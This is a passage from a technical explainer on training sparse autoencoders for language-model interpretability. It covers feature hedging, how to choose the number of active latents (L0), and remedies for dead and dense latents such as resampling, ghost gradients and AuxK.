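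b = P(feature 2 when feature 1 is absent)

c = P(feature 2 when feature 1 is present) − P(feature 2 when feature 1 is absent)

| Relationship between the features | Feature 2 when 1 is present | Feature 2 when 1 is absent | Predicted c | Mixing observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | none |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | positive, under a weak L1 penalty |
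| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative |

The predicted signs are all correct, and the sizes are about right where Chanin and colleagues report them. In the independent case, the bias contained feature 2 with a strength of 0.2. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could occur alone. In that case, a latent containing some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. In the other cases, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

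Hedging is easy to confuse with feature absorption, as in the "animal" latent that stays silent on dogs:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity constraint | reconstruction error |
| Features involved | one implies the other | any correlated pair |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |
| Effect on the affected latent | encoder changes, decoder direction stays clean | both change in the same way |

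Narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same problem because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

To look for hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b for 250 million tokens. They then added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million tokens, while also training a copy without them. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had shifted along those of the new latents, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

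There was more hedging than chance would produce at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than width did. This is some evidence against the claim that L0 is critical, but the test may underestimate the effect of a low L0. Adding latents shows which features had no latent, whereas a low L0 also harms features whose latents exist but can't fire often enough.

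### The two-feature proof

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give a proof that a low L0 favors mixing features. The proof uses two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of strength 1, and an autoencoder with two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, and there are no biases. In their numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%.

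Latent 2 stays fixed on feature 2. Latent 1 has the direction

α × (1, 0) + (1 − α) × (0, 1), rescaled to length 1

so α = 1 is the unmixed latent. When both features are present, the unmixed latent reconstructs feature 1 and misses feature 2, which gives an error of 1. The average loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

At α = 0.6, the direction is (0.83, 0.55). The error rises to 0.308 when feature 1 occurs alone, but falls to 0.077 on the pair. The average loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, just above the minimum of 0.153 at α = 0.62.

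This shows that the unmixed dictionary doesn't minimise the loss. But a better solution appears if latent 2 can move as well:

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error on feature 1 alone | Error on the pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.83, 0.55) | (0, 1) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, latent 1 is clean and latent 2 represents the pair, so the loss is zero. The decoder directions are the same as in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example of absorption. The numbers in the proof therefore establish that the best dictionary gives the pair its own latent, not that it contains a compromise like (0.83, 0.55). These are different failures with different symptoms.

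Hedging returns if feature 2 sometimes occurs alone. Suppose feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair each make up 30% of inputs. Two latents can't reconstruct three directions exactly. The unmixed dictionary has a loss of 0.3. The best possible dictionary has one clean latent and one at about (0.85, 0.53) or its mirror image, and its loss is about 0.115. The proof's conclusion is sound, but this example supports it better than the original does.

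### Correlation and the general theorem

The researchers then extend the argument to any number of features and any k. Suppose latent i tilts slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. On inputs where latent i fires and feature j is present but its own latent isn't among the k selected, the tilt recovers a little of feature j. The error there falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs, the error either stays the same or rises in proportion to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. The slope of the average loss at ε = 0 is therefore

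−2 × P(A) × average of m_i m_j on A

where A is the set of inputs on which the tilt helps, and m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. Since the slope is negative, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum. This is a stronger result than the two-feature proof, because it means that training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The theorem doesn't match the experiments it is meant to explain. It predicts positive mixing whether or not the features are correlated, because feature strengths are positive, so m_i m_j is always positive and the tilt is always towards feature j. In the experiments, negatively correlated features mixed negatively, and uncorrelated ones didn't mix. According to a remark after the proof, correlation can change the sign of the average of m_i m_j, but the proof shows that this product is positive on A.

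The mismatch probably arises because the autoencoder in the theorem has no decoder bias. If b is fixed at zero in the one-latent calculation above, the best c is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present. This is positive even for independent features, as the theorem predicts. With a bias, the autoencoder can supply the average amount of feature 2 on every input, and the latent only has to correct for the difference that feature 1 makes. That difference has the same sign as the correlation, as in the experiments. The calculation covers a missing latent rather than one that can't always fire, but the same reasoning should apply to the part of a feature that the active latents leave out.

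The theorem also applies to the limit on each token rather than the average. Under TopK, any token with more than k features present creates pressure to mix features, even if k equals the true average. BatchTopK can avoid this by giving such tokens more latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but expect their results to apply to TopK. If so, the best k for TopK is probably somewhat higher than the best average for BatchTopK.

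### Similarity between decoder directions

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers need a way to detect mixing without knowing them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the overlap between latents' decoder directions. When many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike if the amounts have the same sign and more opposed if the signs differ.

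The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product after rescaling both to length 1. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The proposed measure, c_dec, ignores the sign and averages over every pair of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

If the true features are at right angles and two latents contain amounts γ_i and γ_j of the same extra feature, the latents' cosine similarity is γ_i γ_j. If every latent contains either +0.2 or −0.2 of the extra feature, c_dec rises from 0 to 0.04.

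Features in a real model overlap, so c_dec never reaches zero. Random directions in n dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about √(2/(πn)), or about 0.017 for Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-entry activation vectors. Adding 0.2 of a shared feature to every random direction would raise this average to about 0.04, an increase that is easy to see. But if only a tenth of the latents contained the feature, 1% of pairs would be affected and c_dec would rise by less than 0.0003. The measure can therefore detect widespread mixing but not mixing confined to a minority of latents.

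In the 50-feature experiment, average c_dec over five runs per setting was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. For JumpReLU autoencoders, c_dec was also lowest at the true L0, and L0 tended to stay at that value as λ varied.

Duplicate latents and latents for closely related features also have similar directions, and both effects may depend on width. So c_dec is only suitable for comparing autoencoders of the same width trained on the same activations. It makes sense to exclude dead latents, since their directions provide no evidence about mixing.

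### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Each autoencoder was trained on 500 million tokens, with three runs at each L0. They compared c_dec with results on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled property of the text from a few latents.

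On Llama, the curve of c_dec against L0 had a clear minimum, like the synthetic curves. On Gemma, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat part. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of around 200, just above the steep rise, and sparse probing worked best there.

A further sweep on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b used a billion tokens and included JumpReLU. c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250–300 for JumpReLU. At low L0, both designs had high c_dec and did poorly on probing. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU also did considerably better on probing.

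This is good evidence that autoencoders with a very low L0 lose something useful, because two quite different measures both got worse as L0 fell well below 200. One of them, c_dec, uses only the decoder and no labels. The evidence that 200 is the correct value is weaker, because probing scores on layer 12 varied by only a few hundredths across the sweep, and the experiments cover a few layers of two small models.

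Most of the public autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, including many trained on larger models. The survey covered autoencoders listed on both Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, and SAELens, a training library, wherever SAELens recorded the L0. The later *Gemma Scope 2* release has target L0s of at most 150. If an L0 of 200–250 is right for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, public autoencoders for that layer generally have too few active latents. That range should not be applied to the whole survey, which covers different models, layers and widths.

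Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. If latents learned at a low L0 are mixtures of features, steering with one would push several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain disappointing steering results, but they didn't test it.

### Is there one right number?

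The flat part of the Gemma curve is a problem because, if c_dec hardly changes over a long range of L0, its exact minimum may depend more on noise than on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low. They think it is most useful where nobody has labelled data for probing, such as in models of biology or chemistry. That is a reasonable use, but it means the measure gives a lower limit for L0 rather than the correct value.

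Different latents may also need different L0 settings. The researchers projected activation vectors onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 12 and plotted the results. A clean latent should have a projection near zero on most tokens, because its feature is usually absent. A latent that mixes features should have a wider spread. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but the plot also had a large hump of strong positive projections. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

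An autoencoder can have the right L0 even when individual latents fire too often or too rarely. For example, if all latents should fire equally often, but half fire 20% too often and the other half 20% too rarely, L0 is exactly right even though every latent's frequency is wrong. JumpReLU can correct some of these errors because it has a separate threshold for each latent, but for BatchTopK, the best L0 is at most a compromise between latents.

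A deeper objection is that the number of features on a token may not be well defined. A token about a poodle could have features for "poodle", "dog", "mammal" and "animal". That could be four features or one, depending on which levels of the hierarchy count. This question doesn't arise in the synthetic data, which are built from a fixed list of separate features. In the "cat" and "dog" example, the dictionary with absorption had a lower L0 than the one with separate latents for "animal" and "dog". Someone who counts "dog" as a single feature would consider the lower L0 correct.

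Hierarchies also affect c_dec. If the language model's direction for "poodle" overlaps with its direction for "dog", a perfect dictionary would have overlapping latents, so the L0 with the least overlap may not be the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their results hold only for features that are directions and can be added together.

They could reply that the argument for a lower limit doesn't require an exact count. However we count, training rewards mixing if, on many tokens, the dictionary has latents for more features than it can activate. I find nothing in their results that answers the objection for an upper limit, where the evidence is also weaker.

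### Quality measures prefer different values

The best L0 also depends on how you measure quality. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that raising k on GPT-2 small made latents harder to explain with simple word patterns. But individual latents became better at detecting labelled properties across 61 datasets, and removing a latent affected fewer of the language model's output words. Both improvements reversed at k = 512.

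Karvonen and colleagues found similar disagreement in 2025, using autoencoders with L0 from 20 to 1,000, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b:

| Test | What a good score means | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires | often low |
| Sparse probing | one latent can detect a labelled property | moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | removing a few latents stops a classifier relying on an irrelevant property | moderate |
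| Feature absorption | general latents don't have unexplained gaps | high |
| Loss recovered | the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions | high |
| RAVEL | changing one fact, such as a city's country, leaves related facts alone | above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | removing one class's latents leaves the detection of other classes intact | above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50–150 as a compromise between eight measures, including readability. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour a higher value of about 200 for the same layer, but they base it on c_dec and probing. The probing tests also differ, as Karvonen and colleagues focus on the single best latent, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's layer 12 test uses 16.

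Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best with an L0 above 400. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which fits the argument about mixing. But if concept separation keeps improving beyond 400, it is hard to argue that 200 is correct for that layer. Either the scores depend on something other than correct features, or the correct L0 is higher than c_dec indicates.

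The readability results are easier to reconcile with a higher L0. Mixing a small amount of an unrelated feature into a latent may barely change the texts on which it fires most strongly, so a description can still predict those texts well. Good explanations at a low L0 are therefore weak evidence that the latents' directions are free of unrelated features. Good explanations still matter to people whose work is reading latents, and these people also benefit from having 50 to read per token instead of 200.

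### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied a different criterion, minimum description length, to sparse autoencoders. Under this criterion, an autoencoder is a way of compressing activation vectors, and the best one needs the fewest bits. A low L0 and a narrow dictionary both save bits.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose L0 for a given width, because it requires all the autoencoders in the comparison to have nearly the same reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error.

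One way around the problem is to also count the bits needed to correct the reconstruction error. With 32,768 latents, listing which 50 are active takes about 540 bits, and listing 200 takes about 1,750. If each value takes 8 bits, the totals are roughly 940 and 3,350. Raising L0 from 50 to 200 therefore adds about 2,400 bits per token to the description of the latents.

To offset those bits, the correction has to be 2,400 bits shorter. If the error is like random noise spread evenly over 2,304 entries, and the correction has a fixed fine precision, halving the squared error saves 1,152 bits. Raising L0 to 200 would therefore have to cut the squared error by a factor of about 4.3, for example from 40% of the variance to 9%. A reduction that large is unlikely, so an L0 of 50 would probably score better under this version of the criterion.

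The calculation depends heavily on the assumptions about precision and noise, but it shows that description length and c_dec can lead to opposite choices. A latent for a frequent combination of features can reduce description length even if the language model doesn't represent that combination as a single feature. Description length is therefore better suited to finding a compact summary than to recovering the model's own features.

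Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention a design by Lee and colleagues (2025) that picks the number of active latents separately for each input. It assumes the features are nearly at right angles to each other and adds latents until their combined length approaches that of the activation vector. This seems to produce a much higher L0 than people usually consider practical.

### A procedure for choosing L0

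1. Decide what the autoencoder is for and choose one or two tests that resemble that use. For reading latents by hand, have people or a language model describe a random sample and check the descriptions on new text. For detecting properties, use sparse probing. For editing a model's behaviour, use a test that checks for side effects.

2. Train at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, keeping the width, data and number of tokens the same. Train each one from scratch, since dictionaries that start with too low an L0 don't fully recover when it rises later. A sweep like this is affordable on small models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used six levels from about 50 to 820 and reports about 17 hours for 30 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, and 60 hours for 30 on the 9-billion-parameter version, using two data-centre graphics processors.

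3. With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, adjust λ automatically so that each run reaches its intended L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply λ by a factor that changes during training. The training program keeps a running average of L0 and raises the factor when L0 is above the target or lowers it when L0 is below. It makes larger changes when L0 is further away, up to a limit, and takes into account how fast L0 is already moving so that it doesn't overshoot. Measure the final L0 on held-out text all the same.

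4. Plot c_dec for the live latents against L0 and look for the elbow. Discard the settings on the steep part to its left. If there is no elbow, the sweep may not go low enough or c_dec may not be informative for that layer, and the choice has to rest on the other tests.

5. Compare the remaining settings on the chosen tests, with at least two training runs at each. Treat differences smaller than those between runs as ties.

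6. Where several settings tie, take the lowest L0 if people will read the latents, because it gives them less to read. For other uses, lean towards the higher end, especially with JumpReLU. In the synthetic experiments, an L0 that was too high left many latents intact, while one that was too low damaged all of them.

Here is how this might work with some invented results:

| L0 | c_dec | Probing score | Descriptions that held up on new text |
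|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.78 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.82 | 82% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.83 | 79% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 73% |
| 800 | 0.019 | 0.80 | 65% |

The rise in c_dec rules out 25 and 50 active latents and makes 100 questionable. If repeated runs differ by 0.01 in probing score, 100, 200 and 400 are tied on that test. The descriptions get noticeably worse at 400. For detecting properties, 200 is a good choice. For reading by hand, it would be worth training another autoencoder at 150 before deciding whether the gain in readability at 100 justifies the extra overlap.

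If you have enough compute for only one run on a middle layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters, an L0 of 100–200 is a reasonable starting point for a dictionary of around 32,000 latents. There is no comparable sweep for much larger models, so it is better to use part of the compute for three short runs at different L0 values than all of it for one long run at a guessed value.

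## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

L0 is only the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so an L0 of 100 can come from a dictionary in which half the latents never fire and a few fire on a third of all tokens. Latents that never fire are a training fault, because they use memory and compute without adding anything to the reconstruction. Many of the latents that fire very often are probably not faults, although researchers used to treat both kinds as faults.

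### How a latent dies

A latent that is off on every token affects neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty, so its gradient is zero and ordinary training doesn't change it. L1, JumpReLU and TopK lead to this state in different ways.

Under an L1 penalty, consider an active latent whose decoder direction d has length 1. The slope of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

λ − 2 d · (x − x̂)

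A training step raises the pre-activation only if the unexplained part of the vector, x − x̂, has a component of more than λ/2 along d. With λ = 1, a component of 0.8 gives the loss a slope of −0.6, so the pre-activation rises, while a component of 0.2 gives a slope of +0.6, so it falls. Early in training, most directions are nearly random and explain little, so the penalty pushes the latent's bias and encoder weights down. Once the pre-activation is below zero on every token, the ReLU blocks the gradient.

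This process also affects the encoder weights. In the widest dictionaries of *Towards Monosemanticity*, most latents fired extremely rarely. Neel Nanda found in a replication that the encoder rows of such latents were almost parallel, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic offered an explanation in February 2024. Its code subtracted b_dec from each activation vector before encoding, so neurons that were only weakly active across the data gave the encoder a nearly constant input. Encoder weights with the opposite sign to that input act as an extra negative bias. The gradient pushed all the failing latents towards the same encoder weights, and their decoder directions stayed random because the latents never became useful.

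A JumpReLU latent stops firing if its threshold θ rises above its highest pre-activation. In the DeepMind recipe, θ goes up whenever the error from switching the latent off at the threshold is smaller than λ, so θ can pass that point if the latent isn't useful at any strength. Under the gradients that Rajamanoharan and colleagues define, nothing can then bring θ back down. With their window of 0.001, the threshold stops receiving a gradient once it is 0.0005 above the highest pre-activation, and the encoder weights get none because the latent is never on.

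TopK has no penalty, but a latent dies if its pre-activation is never among the k largest. Suppose the activation vectors have 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, and are scaled to length 1. The pre-activations of a latent with a random direction have a typical size of about 1/√768 = 0.036. If trained latents fill all k places with values of 0.3 or more, the random latent would need a pre-activation over eight times its typical size to be selected. It stays random while the selected latents keep improving. It can still return by chance if the other latents' values fall.

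When Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without any measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of the latents died, which made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Dead or merely rare

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how long the researcher waits for it to fire. Gao and colleagues wait for 10 million tokens. If a latent fires independently on a share p of tokens, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is about e^(−pN):

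| True firing frequency | Silent for 1 million tokens | 2 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A window of 1 million tokens would therefore count more than a third of the latents in the first row as dead, while a window of 10 million would count almost none. Real latents fire in clusters, so their true chance of not firing within a window is higher. The share of dead latents means little without the window length, and two shares are comparable only if they were measured over windows of the same length.

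Some code sets the window for counting a latent as dead in training steps, so the number of tokens it covers depends on batch size. Ten million tokens is about 2,400 steps with batches of 4,096, but 76 steps with the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used. No latent can count as dead until the first full window has passed, so a dead share of zero before then is meaningless.

A longer sample separates most rare latents from dead ones. Recording each latent's highest pre-activation also helps. A latent that comes close to its threshold on a few related tokens may fire on a rare topic, while one that stays far below its threshold on every kind of text is almost certainly dead.

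### The histogram of firing frequencies

A histogram of firing frequencies gives more detail than the share of dead latents. It plots the base-10 logarithm of each latent's firing frequency, which is the number of times the latent fires over a large sample divided by the number of tokens. Latents that never fired are counted separately because zero has no logarithm. The far left of the plot usually looks ragged because firing counts are whole numbers, and small whole numbers are widely spaced on a log scale.

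These invented counts are for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, each measured on 10 million tokens:

| Firing frequency | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 300 | 1,500 |
| Up to 1 in 1 million | 200 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 9,500 |
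| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,540 | 2,000 |
| More than 1 in 10 | 28 | 68 |

Dead latents make up 0.9% of A and 4.6% of B. Those figures exclude another 13,000 latents in B that almost never fire. A dip in the counts separates these from the rest, whereas rare features should blend gradually into more common ones, as they do in A. The separate group suggests that these latents never learned a useful direction, like the "ultralow density cluster" in Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries.

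Gao and colleagues found no such second group when they measured firing rates over about 15 million tokens. Their training method may have helped remove it, because any latent that had not fired for 10 million tokens received extra gradients. One firing in 10 million tokens is therefore a rough lower limit in their histograms.

### Restarting dead latents

Resampling, the oldest of these remedies, gives dead latents new weights at set points in training. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small four times per run, trying intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps (1.6 and 3.3 billion tokens at their batch size). A latent that dies just after one resampling therefore stays idle for a long time. The baselines still ended with few dead latents, about as many as the TopK runs or fewer. Resampling seems to work less well in larger dictionaries. In January 2024, Anthropic reported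 that very large autoencoders could easily have more than 50% dead latents even with resampling.

Anthropic proposed ghost gradients instead, which train dead latents at every step. The method has five stages:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Run the autoencoder with only those latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential. The exponential is always positive and always has a slope, so every dead latent gets a gradient.
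3. Scale the combined output to half the length of the residual, x − x̂.
4. Compute the squared distance between this output and the residual.
5. Rescale that distance to equal the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The training program treats both scaling factors as constants when it computes gradients. Because the output is shorter than the residual, lengthening it often reduces the distance between them, so the gradient pushes the dead latents' pre-activations up. This works only if the output is within 60 degrees of the residual. At a wider angle, lengthening the output increases the distance, and the gradient helps by turning the decoder directions towards the residual.

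In Anthropic's first tests of the method, few or no latents died, and the autoencoders did at least as well as ones trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, which seemed worthwhile if half of a larger dictionary would otherwise be dead.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit had come from applying ghost gradients to live latents. Anthropic still saw a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference on larger ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that after bug fixes and other changes, several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements, and it revised its view of ghost gradients accordingly. An outside replication found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling.

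### The auxiliary loss for TopK

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the residual but made it cheaper. Their auxiliary loss, called AuxK, takes the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations on each token and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

e = x − x̂

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction from the dead latents. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired in the main autoencoder for 10 million tokens. The small weight of 1/32 keeps the main reconstruction dominant. AuxK reuses the pre-activations computed by the encoder, so it adds about 10% to the computation.

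AuxK trains dead latents at every step to reconstruct what the live latents miss, while resampling intervenes only a few times per run. For example, if the live latents consistently leave out part of the input vector on medical text, some dead latents will learn to represent that part. Their pre-activations on medical text then rise until they are among the k largest.

The exact settings don't matter much. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing 512 with a power of two near half the length of the activation vector. They divide the auxiliary error by a separate constant for each token, because the residual's size changes during training. In very large runs, the loss occasionally became undefined, and they set it to zero when it did.

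In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining AuxK with a better encoder initialization. With either or both, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. The largest dictionary had 16 million latents, and 7% of them, over a million, were dead at the end of training. That share might have fallen further with more training, since there wasn't enough compute to train the dictionary to convergence.

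### Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder

If a latent's encoder row and decoder direction start out random and unrelated, the latent often fires on tokens where its direction makes the reconstruction worse. Training then pushes its pre-activation down, which can stop it from firing at all.

Researchers avoid this by initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose, which makes each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With no bias, the latent then fires only on vectors that have a positive component along that direction. Training can later change the encoder and decoder separately. Gao and colleagues found that this initialization also substantially reduced reconstruction error.

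Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used the same starting point, with decoder directions of length 0.05 to 1. It brought the share of dead latents in Anthropic's L1 autoencoders below 1%, measured over a window of 10 million samples, and neither resampling nor ghost gradients improved the loss further. Anthropic also changed several other things, so we can't credit the result to the starting weights alone. In particular, λ now rose from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength.

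In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1 autoencoders without an auxiliary loss, and dead latents caused no problems as long as λ rose gradually. For L1, copied starting weights and a λ warm-up are therefore worth trying before anything more complicated.

### Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU

Anthropic calls the penalty on inactive latents in its January 2025 recipe the pre-act loss:

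pre-act loss = λ_P Σ_i ReLU(θ_i − f_i) ‖d_i‖, with λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶

Here f_i is the latent's value after the threshold. Only inactive latents add to this loss, because an active latent has f_i above θ_i. Each inactive latent has f_i = 0 and adds λ_P θ_i ‖d_i‖, however far its pre-activation is below the threshold. Minimizing the loss as printed therefore lowers the thresholds of inactive latents and shortens their decoder vectors, but their encoder weights and biases get no gradient from it.

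If the loss uses the pre-activation z_i instead of f_i, it grows with the distance below the threshold, so every token on which the latent is inactive lowers the threshold and raises the pre-activation. This matters most for a latent whose pre-activations are all negative. Anthropic's thresholds are exponentials and can't fall below zero, so the printed formula can never revive such a latent by itself. The version with z_i can, because it trains the bias and the encoder row.

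Anthropic writes that the loss provides a gradient whenever a latent is inactive, which is true of both versions. The loss's name suggests that it uses the pre-activation, but anyone reimplementing the recipe should check which value the code uses.

The pre-act loss can have a tiny coefficient because it acts on almost every token, whereas ordinary gradients reach a latent only when it fires, and because the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. At Anthropic's suggested learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a dead latent's threshold could halve in about 3,500 steps, or 114 million tokens. Unlike AuxK, the pre-act loss does not use the residual. It makes latents easier to activate, and the reconstruction error has to train them once they fire.

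The recipe also sets the encoder biases so that each latent starts out firing on a fraction 10,000/M of tokens. This involves computing each latent's pre-activations without a bias on a sample of activation vectors, then finding the level they exceed on that fraction of tokens. The bias is the threshold minus that level.

At the start of training, each latent fires on a fraction of tokens equal to 10,000 divided by the number of latents, so L0 starts near 10,000 at any width. That fraction is 7.6% with 131,072 latents and 1% with about a million, which gives every latent plenty of gradients before the sparsity penalty becomes strong. Dictionaries with fewer than 10,000 latents need a lower starting L0, because the formula gives them more than 100%.

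This setup also keeps the thresholds trainable. Anthropic initializes the encoder rows as copies of the decoder directions, multiplied by n/M. With vectors of n = 2,304 entries and M = 131,072 latents, the rows are so short that pre-activations differ between tokens by only about 0.01. The biases place them all near the threshold, well inside a window of width 2, so nearly every token initially produces a gradient for every threshold.

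Anthropic calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful and thinks the bias settings are important for avoiding dead latents, but it gives no measurements of either one's effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had few dead JumpReLU latents without using either technique. One possible reason is that Anthropic's tanh penalty pushes pre-activations down, much as L1 does, while the DeepMind penalty acts only on thresholds. Even with the DeepMind design, 41% of latents died in the JumpReLU transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained.

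### Dead latents at low L0

*SynthSAEBench* also tests how dead latents depend on sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million synthetic vectors, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each setting. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a million samples. BatchTopK autoencoders had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, and Matryoshka autoencoders had many more. Both used an auxiliary loss like AuxK.

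Many of these latents weren't completely dead but fired far less than once per million samples. Very rare features don't explain such low firing rates here, although they might in a language model. Even the rarest synthetic feature has a base probability of 1 in 2,000, so it should appear about 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

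The auxiliary loss is partly responsible for the dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. The first 128 latents must reconstruct the vector without the rest, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048. The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the small residual of the full dictionary, but a dead latent among the first 128 needs to help reduce the much larger residual that those 128 leave. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0, but didn't eliminate them.

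Matching pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents at any setting. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, which may let more latents fire. But their decoder directions matched the true features poorly, so having no dead latents is weak evidence of a good dictionary.

### Why dense latents looked like faults

Dense latents, at the other end of the histogram, fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at most 0.06% of the latents in each of their JumpReLU dictionaries were dense, or fewer than 79 of the roughly 131,000. The sparsest dictionaries had almost none.

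Dense latents were suspect partly because a method for finding rarely active directions shouldn't produce latents that are active on a third of all text. They are also hard to label from examples, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found them less interpretable than other latents, though their interpretability improved in sparser autoencoders. An L0 penalty does little to discourage a useful dense latent, because it adds the same λ for each token on which the latent fires, whether the latent's value is small or large.

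Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could remove dense latents, but warned that removing them might eliminate JumpReLU's advantage over the Gated design, which has fewer of them. If so, dense latents contribute to reconstruction, whether or not people can interpret them. *Gemma Scope 2* later included a penalty on dense latents.

### The retraining test

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the language model's activations. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using activations from a billion tokens, and identified the autoencoder's dense latents. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lies in the space spanned by those latents' directions, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

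If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, they should reappear in the remaining space. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a third autoencoder after removing the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the whole experiment with 16,384 latents and with 32,768.

At both widths, the autoencoder trained without the dense directions had almost no dense latents, while the control had many. The number of dense latents in each run levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training doesn't remove them.

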